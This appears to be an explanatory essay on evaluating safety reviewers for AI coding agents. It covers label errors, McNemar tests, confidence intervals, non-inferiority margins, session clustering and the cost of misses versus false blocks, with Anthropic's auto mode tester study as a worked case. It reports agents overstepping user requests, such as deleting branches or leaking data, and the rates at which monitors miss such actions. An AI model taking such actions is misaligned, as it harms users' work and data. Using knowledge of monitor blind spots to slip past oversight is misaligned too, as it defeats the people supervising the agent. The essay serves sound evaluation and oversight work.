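Only 24 of the 20,000 labels are wrong, so the labeller is 99.88% accurate. It recognises 96% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones, which is better than the labeller in the previous example on both measures. A company that chose its labeller by overall accuracy would pick this one and get a much more misleading comparison.

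The numbers here are invented, but the direction of the error is realistic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The graders inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The inflation was especially large for models from the same company as the grader. Using a different type of grader may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, which is a different kind of automated judge.

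Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a new test and the reference test fail on the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects half of all infections and never flags a healthy person. If the two tests err independently, the measured detection rate of a new test that catches 80% of infections is also 80%. If their errors among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate rises to 96%.

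### Correcting for known error rates

If a company knows how often its labeller errs, it can try to work backwards from the labels to the truth. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed a correction for estimating how common a disease is. In the terms used here, it is

true number unsafe = (number labelled unsafe − *f* × number of actions) / (*s* − *f*)

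For the labeller who marks 294 of the 20,000 actions as unsafe, this gives (294 − 200)/0.94 = 100, which is correct. The company can apply the same formula to the 234 actions that the candidate blocks, 81.3 of which are labelled unsafe. The result is (81.3 − 2.34)/0.94 = 84, so the candidate's catch rate is 84%. The incumbent's is 76%.

These results are exact because *s* and *f* are known exactly. In practice the company has to estimate them, and a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. If it estimated *f* at 0.8% instead of 1%, it would put the candidate's catch rate at 59%, and if it estimated 1.2%, it would get 145%. Measuring *f* to within 0.2 points would take about 9,500 safe actions with known labels, nearly half the size of the log. Rechecking the 294 "unsafe" labels would take far less work.

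Impossible results like the 145% occur in real studies too. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested a correction of this type in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* and warn that it can fail when fewer than 10% of people have the disease. They applied it to data on two devices for detecting tooth decay, where about 6% of the teeth were decayed, and got catch rates of 104% and 109%.

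The correction also assumes that the labeller and the reviewer err independently. For the labels that share the candidate's errors, it gives the correct total of 100 unsafe actions but raises the candidate's catch rate from 90% to 108%. It treats the labeller's 20 false alarms as evenly spread over all the safe actions, but they all fall on actions that the candidate blocked.

A wrong correction can also produce a plausible number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two models on biology questions, using a third model, Mistral Large, to grade the answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but its uncorrected score was 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that deficit to 33 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The shared rates were wrong for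 this comparison because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

A company makes a similar assumption if it estimates *s* and *f* once and uses them for both reviewers. To check this assumption, the company needs separate error rates for the actions that only the candidate blocks and those that only the incumbent blocks. These two groups contain 190 actions in total, so the company might as well have experts label them all.

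### Combining expert labels with model labels

In a much larger log, experts might be unable to label every disagreement. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine a few trusted labels with many from a model. The model labels everything, and experts label a random sample. The analyst uses the sample to estimate the average error in the model's labels, then subtracts it from the model's result. The method makes no assumption about how the model errs, so it can correct for errors the model shares with the candidate.

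For example, with the 24 shared errors in the labels, the candidate leads by 34 − 2 = 32 catches. If experts relabel a random 95 of the 190 disagreements, they will find about 12 of the errors, each of which had raised the candidate's lead by one. Doubling the 12 to cover all 190 disagreements gives a correction of 24, which leaves the true lead of 32 − 24 = 8.

That is the average result, but the random draw of the 95 would typically move the estimate by four or five catches in either direction. The experts could have got an estimate about as precise by ignoring the model, counting the unsafe disagreements in their own sample and doubling the result, because the model's labels are too poor to add anything here. *PPI++* (2023) improves on the original method by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less useful, so that bad labels don't make the estimate worse than one based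 on the experts' labels alone.

The experts' sample also has to resemble the log. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the sample's base rate differs from the log's. Suppose the company used the labeller who recognises 95% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and took its expert labels from a planted set that was half unsafe. The labeller would call 48% of that set unsafe instead of 50%, so the method would add two points to the 1.47% of actions labelled unsafe in the log. The estimated base rate would be about 3.5%, seven times the true 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen's correction would still give 0.5%, because it only requires *s* and *f* to be the same in both sets.

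Adding a model as a judge may not be worth the trouble. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough for its corrected results to be more precise than the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, but recognising whether "clean up old branches" covers a branch on the server seems closer in difficulty to Chatbot Arena.

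### How many labels would have to change

None of these methods can guarantee that the labels are good enough. A tipping-point check instead calculates how many labels would have to change before the conclusion changed.

In the example, the candidate leads 14 catches to 6. The lead shrinks by one if an action that only the candidate caught turns out to be safe, or if one of the 60 safe actions that only the incumbent blocked turns out to be unsafe. Eight such label changes would produce a tie, and nine would put the incumbent ahead. If the company had decided to switch only for a gain of at least five catches, four changes would be enough to prevent the switch.

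Changing the label on an action doesn't affect the lead if the reviewers agree on that action, so the disagreements need the most careful labelling. But "unsafe" labels on actions that both reviewers allowed do affect the catch rates. The labeller in the first example mistakenly labelled 199 safe actions "unsafe", and both reviewers had allowed 197 of them. A company that wants both results right can recheck all 190 disagreements and all 294 "unsafe" labels. The two groups overlap, so this comes to about 463 actions, or just under four hours of work.

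Changing labels at random is a much weaker test. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of their reference labels, their estimate of the average correlation between errors in their main group of judges stayed between 0.208 and 0.226. The lead in the invented log would also change little, because randomly flipping 1% of the labels would change about 200 of them, but only about two would be on disagreements. A labeller with the wrong bias could easily make the eight changes that matter.

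Whether a margin of eight is safe depends on how many mistakes the labeller is likely to make on those actions. A labeller with an *s* of 95% and an *f* of 1%, making mistakes at random, would get only one or two of the 74 relevant labels wrong. But the actions on which reviewers disagree tend to be the hard ones. If the two human labellers had disagreed on nine of the 14 candidate-only catches, the candidate's lead would depend on the adjudicator's opinion. The company could count every disputed or unclear action against the candidate and check whether it still came out ahead.

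The check can also make a result look more secure than it is. With the 24 shared errors in place, the lead is 32, so it would take 32 changes to produce a tie, four times as many as with correct labels.

### Rechecking only the candidate's apparent errors

When a new reviewer does badly on some actions, its developers look at those actions first. Sometimes they find that the reviewer was right and the label was wrong, so they correct the label. Even if each correction is justified, the result is biased towards the new reviewer because nobody looks for labels that were wrong in its favour.

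Suppose the labeller made six mistakes among the disagreements, marking three real candidate-only catches "safe" and three candidate-only false blocks "unsafe". The mistakes cancel out, so the count is still 14 against 6. The developers then review everything that the candidate seems to have got wrong. They correct the labels on the three real catches, which makes the count 17 against 6. They don't review the three false blocks, which look like successes, so those still count as catches. The review has corrected three labels but moved the estimated lead from 8, which was correct, to 11.

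Auto-review's score would have risen in the same way if OpenAI's researchers had changed the label to "safe" for missed attacks they considered minor, without also reconsidering the attacks Auto-review had blocked.

The fair procedure is to recheck all 190 disagreements, or a random sample of them, with both reviewers' verdicts hidden. The company still can't assume that the agreements are correct, which was the error in discrepant analysis. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used blind rechecking in *Trace2World*, which compared methods of building simulated phone apps. An automated reviewer judged how faithfully each method reproduced real workflows, and people then relabelled 1,200 of the same cases without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 90.2%, and the ranking of the methods didn't change. That was good enough for a comparison in which the best method scored 91.1% and the next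 59.8%. But in the invented example, changing one in ten of the labels among the disagreements would mean 19 changes, more than twice the number needed to erase the candidate's lead.

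## Counting and testing the paired differences

Even if every label is correct, a lead of 14 catches to 6 could be luck. The company knows exactly how the two reviewers compare on its 20,000 recorded actions, but it is choosing a reviewer for next month's actions, and another month's log might have given 11 to 9, or 8 to 12. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language model test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. We can treat a log of agent actions the same way and estimate how much the result would typically vary between draws.

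### Separate tables for unsafe and safe actions

Blocking is correct only when an action is unsafe, so safe and unsafe actions need separate tables. If the tables were merged, the candidate would be right in 74 of the 190 disagreements (14 unsafe actions it blocked and 60 safe ones it allowed) and the incumbent in 116 (6 and 110). The incumbent would look better even though it catches fewer unsafe actions, because a leaked password would count the same as a needless interruption and most of the disagreements are about safe actions.

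Medical researchers separate their cases for the same reason. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* puts people with a disease in one table and people without it in another, and compares two diagnostic tests within each table.

Within a table, only the actions on which the reviewers disagree help show which reviewer is better. The 70 unsafe actions that both block and the 10 that both allow show how hard the actions were, but they don't favor either reviewer.

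### McNemar's test

If the two reviewers are equally good at catching unsafe actions, an action that only one of them catches is as likely to be caught by the candidate as by the incumbent. Each disagreement is then like a toss of a fair coin. The company has 20 disagreements, equivalent to 14 heads and 6 tails. McNemar's test (1947) gives the probability that 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly.

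Twenty tosses can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different orders, and 60,460 of these contain six tails or fewer. The chance of a split at least this favourable to the candidate is therefore 60,460/1,048,576, or 5.8%. A split of 14 to 6 for the incumbent would have been just as surprising, so the analyst doubles the figure to 11.5%. This is the exact two-sided p-value, 0.115. Equally good reviewers would produce a result this lopsided about one time in nine, which is too often to rule out luck by the usual standard of 0.05. (The p-value is not the probability that the reviewers are equally good. It is calculated on the assumption that they are.)

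The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often different versions of the test would find a difference where none existed, across 9,595 scenarios. The intended rate was 5%, but the exact version averaged only 2.0%, so it also misses more real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For 14 against 6, the mid-p value is 0.078.

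Many researchers still use the versions that Fagerland and colleagues advise against. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) calls it standard practice to use the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and a chi-squared test with a continuity correction for more. The choice can decide whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' examples, 161 cancer patients had a further course of treatment, and those whose results changed afterward split 16 to 6. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. An analyst should therefore choose the version before seeing the counts.

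The false blocks split 110 to 60, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.0002 and a mid-p value of about 0.0001. The company therefore has strong evidence that the candidate will interrupt more harmless work, but only weak evidence that it will catch more dangerous actions. This awkward position is probably common, since most disagreements are over safe actions.

### The size of the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference is. For that, let *b* be the number of actions that only the candidate blocks, *c* the number that only the incumbent blocks, and *n* the number of actions in the table. Then:

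- difference in block rates = (*b* − *c*)/*n*
- standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary between logs. For the unsafe actions it is √(20 − 64/100)/100, or 4.4 percentage points. A simple 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from −0.6 to 16.6 points. The candidate could be slightly worse than the incumbent, or it could catch another sixth of all unsafe actions.

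| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions in the table | 100 | 19,900 |
| Only the candidate blocks | 14 | 110 |
| Only the incumbent blocks | 6 | 60 |
| Difference in block rates | 8 points | 0.25 points |
| Standard error | 4.4 points | 0.066 points |
| 95% interval | −0.6 to 16.6 points | 0.12 to 0.38 points |

The interval for the safe actions looks tiny, but 0.12 to 0.38 points of 19,900 actions is roughly 25 to 75 extra interruptions.

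Pairing makes these intervals narrower. If the reviewers had judged two separate sets of 100 unsafe actions and scored 84% and 76%, the standard error would have been 5.6 points. To reduce it to 4.4 points, the company would have needed about 164 unsafe actions for each reviewer, or 328 in total instead of 100. Pairing reduces the error because two models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, and Miller calls this reduction "free".

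A company that has labelled only the actions at least one reviewer blocked doesn't know *n*, but it can still get an interval for the ratio of the two catch rates. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* gives the standard error of the ratio's logarithm as the square root of the number of disagreements divided by the product of the two totals. Here that is √(20/(84 × 76)), or 0.056, so the ratio of 1.11 has a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.23.

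The simple interval assumes that the estimate follows a bell-shaped curve, which is a poor assumption when there are very few disagreements. Newcombe's and Tango's intervals work better with small counts. For the invented example, they run from −0.9 to 17.0 and from −0.8 to 17.3 points, so it hardly matters which one the company uses. But if the two reviewers had given the same verdict on all 100 unsafe actions, the simple standard error would be zero and the simple interval would run from 0 to 0, as if the company had proved the reviewers identical. Tango's interval would run from −3.7 to 3.7 points. Tango's interval also always agrees with the large-sample version of McNemar's test, so a company won't get a significant result with an interval that includes zero.

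### Non-inferiority

Sometimes a company doesn't need the new reviewer to catch more. It may be cheaper, or it may replace a person who has better things to do, and then it's enough that the catch rate doesn't fall by much. A non-inferiority test checks this. The company first fixes a margin, the largest loss in catch rate that it would accept, and then tries to rule out a loss that large. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* writes the two hypotheses as

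H₀: θ ≤ −δ  versus  H₁: θ > −δ

where θ is the new reviewer's catch rate minus the existing one's, and δ is the margin. In practice, the analyst checks whether the whole confidence interval lies above −δ.

With a margin of 5 points, the candidate in the example passes the non-inferiority test, because the lower end of its interval, −0.6, is above −5. It has not been shown to be better, because the interval includes zero. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, which tested AI on 275,900 mammograms, also tested for superiority only after a result had passed for non-inferiority, and used the same interval for both tests.

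The company has to set the margin before it sees the results. If it had already seen the −0.6, it could pick a margin of 1 point and claim to have applied a very strict standard. A margin in points also allows a larger proportional loss when the existing rate is low. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, compared two human readers with one human and an AI on the mammograms of 45,602 women, with pairs of readers settling the cases that needed arbitration. The margin was 5 points. The human readers caught only 48.0% of cancers, because the researchers also counted those discovered up to 39 months later, so a loss of 5 points would be more than a tenth of the cancers the human readers found. This didn't affect the conclusion, because the arm with AI caught 49.2%, and the interval for the difference ran from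 −0.7 to 3.2 points. The mammogram study with 275,900 cases didn't have this problem, because its margin was 10% of the existing rate.

A non-significant difference is no substitute for this test. Suppose the two reviewers in the invented example changed places, so that the candidate had 6 catches of its own and the incumbent 14. The p-value would still be 0.115, so it would be true to report "no significant difference" even though the candidate had let through eight more dangerous actions than the incumbent. The interval would run from −16.6 to 0.6 points, far beyond the margin. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that an ordinary p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but can never support it. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) words such results well, as "no effect detectable at this design's power" and never as "no effect".

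Padding the test set with easy cases makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. With the 900 easy planted attacks that shrink the gap from 8 points to 0.8, even the worse candidate would pass, because its interval would run from −1.7 to 0.1. A margin therefore means little unless the company also fixes the set of actions it applies to.

### How many unsafe actions are enough

With 100 unsafe actions, the company was never very likely to get a significant result. If the true rates of disagreement are 14% and 6%, the chance of one (the power of the test) is only about 43%. Researchers usually plan for 80%. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol for a dental trial, uses a standard formula for the number of cases:

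*n* = [*z*₁√*d* + *z*₂√(*d* − Δ²)]² / Δ²

Here *d* is the share of unsafe actions on which the reviewers disagree, and Δ is the difference in catch rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. With *d* = 0.20 and Δ = 0.08, the formula gives 243 unsafe actions. At a base rate of 0.5%, the company would need about 243/0.005 = 48,600 random actions to find that many.

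McNemar's test needs labels only for the actions on which the two reviewers disagree. A log of 48,600 actions would contain about 462 of these, and labelling them at 30 seconds each would take just under four hours. Recording and replaying the other 48,000 actions takes computer time, but nobody has to read them.

The figure of 243 depends on guesses about how often the reviewers disagree and how large the new reviewer's lead is. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for how often two tests can be expected to disagree. Reviewers with catch rates of 84% and 76% must disagree on at least 8% of unsafe actions, and they would disagree on about 32% if their verdicts were unrelated. The company would need 96 unsafe actions at 8% disagreement and about 394 at 32%. Disagreement will probably be near the low end for a new version of the same reviewer,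 and nearer the high end if a model replaces a person. The size of the lead matters even more. If the reviewers disagree on 20% of unsafe actions but the true lead is 5 points instead of 8, the company needs about 626.

Showing non-inferiority takes fewer unsafe actions than showing superiority only if the new reviewer is actually better. *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra for detection of Mycobacterium tuberculosis and rifampicin resistance* reports a study that compared a new version of a tuberculosis test with the old one on the same specimens. The study aimed for non-inferiority because proving superiority would have required too many patients. If the new reviewer has a true lead of 8 points, roughly 90 unsafe actions are enough to show that it is no more than 5 points worse than the existing one. But if the two reviewers are equally good and disagree on 20% of unsafe actions, showing this takes around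 630.

### When the candidate loses nothing

If the candidate caught everything that the incumbent caught, the count of incumbent-only catches would be zero, but the true rate of such losses could still be above zero. If that rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no losses among *n* unsafe actions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* calls this the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no losses in 100 unsafe actions, the company can be 95% confident that the candidate would lose no more than about 3% of unsafe actions. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 unsafe actions with no losses.

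The rule also helps with published results. In the Trajectory Labs prompt-injection test, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode, which gives an upper limit of 3/720, or 0.4%. But if the ten runs of each scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the limit is closer to 3/72, or 4.2%. Neither limit covers kinds of attack outside the 72 scenarios.

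### Disagreements from the same session

The fair-coin comparison treats each disagreement as a separate toss. Agent actions often aren't separate, because one session can repeat the same mistake many times. Suppose nine of the 14 candidate-only catches came from a single session, in which the agent misread "clean up old branches" and tried to delete nine branches. The incumbent judged that the request covered the deletions, and the candidate judged that it didn't. If the company counted those nine catches as one disagreement, the score would be 6 to 6.

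Counting each session once is crude, since letting through nine deletions is worse than letting through one. A better method counts all nine but gives them to the same reviewer on a single coin toss. The company then tosses a separate coin for each of the other 11 disagreements. A lead of eight or more for either reviewer now comes up about 73% of the time, compared with 11.5% before, so the apparent evidence for the candidate disappears.

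The standard error can be adjusted too. Miller's version adds up the differences within each group of related questions before squaring them, so nine catches in the same direction within one group increase the standard error more than they would if counted separately. If the other 91 unsafe actions each came from a different session, the standard error rises from 4.4 to 9.0 points, and the interval widens to −9.6 to 25.6. The candidate would then no longer pass the non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points.

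Another approach is to resample whole sessions. The company draws sessions at random from the log, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has as many as it started with, and then recalculates the lead. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as its interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions this way, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together. In the invented log, about 37% of the resamples would leave out the session with the nine deletions, and in those the incumbent would be slightly ahead on average. One session is weak evidence however it is analyzed, so the company would learn more from reading that session than from more calculation.

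Clustering on this scale does occur. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* compared ways of writing software tests by checking which ones detected planted bugs. In one comparison, 64 of the 105 disagreements came from a single software package. The paper acknowledges that its main test treated all the bugs as independent, and it also reports each package separately. In Miller's data, the adjustment made the standard error three times as large on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on another reading test. We can't know in advance which of these two reading tests a log will resemble.

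Warren and colleagues used Obuchowski's extension of McNemar's test, which accounts for clusters. For agent actions, the session is a natural first choice of cluster, but it may be too small. A developer who writes vague requests every day will produce similar disagreements in many sessions, and then the company should group the actions by user. Free software can do most of this. For example, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, handles paired and clustered data.

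### Repeated runs and subgroups

Repeated runs are another kind of cluster. If each reviewer judges every action ten times to measure its run-to-run variation, the company has 1,000 pairs of verdicts on unsafe actions but still only 100 unsafe actions. Putting all 1,000 pairs into McNemar's test would make small chance differences look significant. The company can instead average each reviewer's ten verdicts on an action and analyse the 100 differences between the averages. Running each reviewer only once is also valid. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on bias in medical AI agents, shows that with one run per case under each condition, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way, as long as both conditions have the same underlying rate on each case.

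*Instability Floors* also found in simulations that McNemar's test has almost no power to detect effects that point in opposite directions. If a new reviewer caught ten more uploads and ten fewer deletions, the count would be 10 against 10 and the p-value would be 1, even though the switch would change a lot. It therefore makes sense to look at different kinds of action separately, but there may be too few disagreements to test. If the 20 disagreements in the invented example were divided evenly among five kinds of action, each kind would have four. Even a split of 4 to 0 has a mid-p value of 0.063, so no kind could reach significance, and it's better to read the four cases.

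In a larger log, the danger is finding differences that are due to chance. Warren and colleagues examined 29 subgroups without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if the AI had made no difference in any of them, we would expect one or two p-values below 0.05. For example, the arm with AI caught 5.7 points fewer cancers on images from Siemens machines, but that subgroup had only 35 cancers, and Warren and colleagues rightly give the result little weight.

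*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of six p-values by six, the next by five, and so on. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests agents on the design of scientific instruments, leaves its p-values unadjusted but advises readers to treat only those below 0.001 as confirmed. It also reports the disagreement counts next to each p-value, as any comparison of reviewers should, so that readers can see how few cases a result depends on.

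### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a paired comparison between people and auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

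The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. Both therefore blocked 937 − 800 = 137 commands, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| Planted commands | Tester blocks | Tester approves | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocks | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allows | 6 | 110 | 116 |
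| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The difference is 794/1,053, or 75.4 percentage points. The standard error is √(806 − 794²/1,053)/1,053, or 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 72.7 to 78.1. McNemar's test isn't needed here, because luck wouldn't produce 800 pairs that differ in one direction and only 6 in the other. Each tester saw only one planted command, so no careless tester could have contributed dozens of the 800.

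The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. If one of them had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the two together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more carefully, so this may understate the benefit of a second check. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

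It is harder to judge how far the result applies outside the study. The testers were paid to finish a coding task and had nothing of their own to lose, so they had good reason to click "approve" and carry on. Developers working on their own code probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even if they caught four times as many as the testers did, auto mode would still be about 35 percentage points ahead.

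The 89% is also a catch rate for blatant dangers, since the commands were "clearly dangerous" and the study inserted them into sessions where the user hadn't asked for anything of the kind. Such commands are easy to catch for a classifier that checks actions against the user's requests. Its 17% miss rate on real overeager actions suggests that it does worse when a vague request might cover the action.

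More seriously, Anthropic reports no matching set of safe commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have beaten the testers by 910 to 0. Auto mode isn't such a reviewer, because it blocked only about 0.4% of the actions in Anthropic's internal traffic. But those were different actions, and no testers judged them, so the study gives only the table for unsafe actions. Replaying a few hundred ordinary commands that the same testers had approved would have supplied much of the table for safe actions.

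Finally, Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product and published only a summary, which doesn't include the commands or state how many different ones there were. The margin of error on auto mode's 89% catch rate depends on that number. If every tester had seen a different command, the margin would be about 2 points. If there were only ten commands, each shown to about 105 people, and auto mode gave nearly the same verdict each time it judged the same one, the margin would be closer to 19 points, because nearly all of its 116 misses could come from one command that it always allows.

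## Weighing missed unsafe actions against false blocks

A company with both tables still has to decide whether eight more catches are worth fifty more false blocks. The obvious single number is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, but it gives a bad answer:

| Reviewer | Correct verdicts out of 20,000 | Accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allows everything | 19,900 | 99.5% | 0% |
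| Incumbent | 19,876 | 99.4% | 76% |
| Candidate | 19,834 | 99.2% | 84% |

The ranking by accuracy is the reverse of the ranking by catch rate, because accuracy gives equal weight to a missed unsafe action that leaks a password and a false block that causes a needless retry.

The F1 score, popular in machine learning, has a similar problem. It combines the catch rate with precision, the share of a reviewer's blocks that are correct. In the invented example, the incumbent scores 0.55 and the candidate 0.50. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, compare four hypothetical tests for a cancer that becomes incurable if doctors miss it. F1 is highest for the test that misses 40% of the cancers. Raising a setting called β gives the catch rate more weight, and with β at 2 the candidate scores slightly higher than the incumbent. But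 Assel and Vickers show that the appropriate β depends on how common the disease is, so nobody can sensibly fix it in advance.

### What each mistake costs

The harm from a missed unsafe action varies widely. Anthropic's severity scale ranges from an agent overwriting a scratch file, which is easy to undo, to an irreversible leak of a company's entire source code.

According to Anthropic, a false block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent can usually find another way after a denial. Repeated false blocks are more disruptive. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or terminates if it is running without a user interface. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven denials and had to wait for the user after the other three.

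Frequent interruptions can also lead users to turn the reviewer off. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer enforces any limits. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. Most of these users were probably avoiding manual prompts, but a reviewer that blocks too much could lead people to switch it off for the same reason. If the candidate's extra false blocks led a tenth of users to do so, and those users accounted for a tenth of the unsafe actions, it would catch about 76 of the 100 unsafe actions, which is no better than the incumbent.

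### The break-even ratio

Suppose one missed unsafe action is as bad as *k* false blocks. The existing reviewer's 24 misses and 100 false blocks are then equivalent to 24*k* + 100 false blocks, and the new reviewer's 16 misses and 150 false blocks are equivalent to 16*k* + 150. The new reviewer does better when 8*k* > 50, or *k* > 6.25.

For any two reviewers, let *p* be the base rate, Δ*C* the candidate's gain in catch rate and Δ*F* its increase in false-block rate. If both are positive, the candidate is preferable when

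*k* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (Δ*F*/Δ*C*)

In the example this is 199 × (0.0025126/0.08), or 6.25. The first factor is the number of safe actions for every unsafe one, so the answer depends heavily on the base rate even if neither reviewer changes:

| Base rate | Extra catches per 20,000 actions | Extra false blocks | Break-even *k* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 0.8 | 50 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 50 | 31 |
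| 0.5% | 8 | 50 | 6.25 |
| 1% | 16 | 50 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 80 | 48 | 0.6 |

On a planted set that is half unsafe, the break-even *k* would be 0.03, and almost anyone would choose the candidate. A company should therefore use the base rate of its own traffic.

A rough estimate of *k* is often good enough. Suppose three in seven false blocks stop the agent until the user responds, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and each stop loses five minutes. The average false block then loses a little over two minutes. Some of OpenAI's seven denials were presumably correct, so this is only a guide. If a developer needs a full working day to rewrite a deleted branch, missing the deletion loses as much time as about 220 false blocks, so *k* is far above 6.25. If she can restore the branch from a backup in ten minutes, *k* is below five, and the company should keep the existing reviewer.

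### Net benefit

Doctors weigh missed diseases against unnecessary treatment in much the same way. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) starts from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. For a reviewer, the threshold is the lowest probability of an unsafe action at which the company would want to block the action.

If an action is unsafe with probability *q*, blocking it saves *qk* on average and costs 1 − *q*. Blocking is worthwhile when *qk* > 1 − *q*, so the threshold probability *t* is 1/(*k* + 1). The net benefit of a reviewer that has judged *N* actions is

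net benefit = catches/*N* − (false blocks/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Since *t*/(1 − *t*) equals 1/*k*, this subtracts one catch for every *k* false blocks. Vickers, Cronin and Gönen (2012), in *A simple decision analytic solution*, apply the idea to choosing between two tests when one is more sensitive and the other more specific, which is the company's situation.

Here is the net benefit for the invented log, multiplied by 20,000 so that the unit is catches:

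| *k* | Allow everything | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | −24 | −66 |
| 5 | 0 | 56 | 54 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 | 71 | 76.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 | 82.5 |

If a miss were no worse than a false block, the company would do best with no reviewer. Blocking every action would add 16 catches to the candidate's 84 and 19,750 false blocks to its 150, so it becomes the best of these options when *k* is above about 1,234. Someone who would accept any number of false blocks to prevent a single miss is in effect arguing against running the agent, since that position requires blocking everything.

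It's easy to be off by one when converting a threshold into a ratio, because the ratio counts only the false positives. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%, but only nine of those biopsies are unnecessary, so *k* is 9. Similarly, the candidate makes 58 more blocks than the incumbent and catches eight more unsafe actions. That is 7.25 extra blocks per extra catch, of which 6.25 are false.

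Assel and Vickers also show that the best test can change with the base rate even when preferences stay fixed. With a threshold of 10%, the best of their four tests is the one that detects 99% of cancers when 20% of patients have cancer, the one that detects 90% when 12.5% do, and the one that detects 60% when 9% do.

The difference between the reviewers might be due to chance, but Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that the best choice is usually the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Their example is someone rushing home who can take either a bus that has averaged 30 minutes or one that has averaged 35. That person should take the faster bus even if the difference isn't significant.

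This argument works well for choosing a bus, but replacing a reviewer takes more effort, and the company can wait for more data. The candidate's gain of eight catches has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 16.6. At the top of that range, the break-even *k* is 3. At the bottom, the candidate catches slightly fewer unsafe actions and interrupts more, so no value of *k* would justify the switch.

### Anthropic's two stages

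If auto mode's fast filter blocked every action it flagged, it would have a false-block rate of 8.5% and miss 6.6% of real overeager actions, according to Anthropic. Adding the second stage, which reconsiders the flagged actions, lowers the false-block rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

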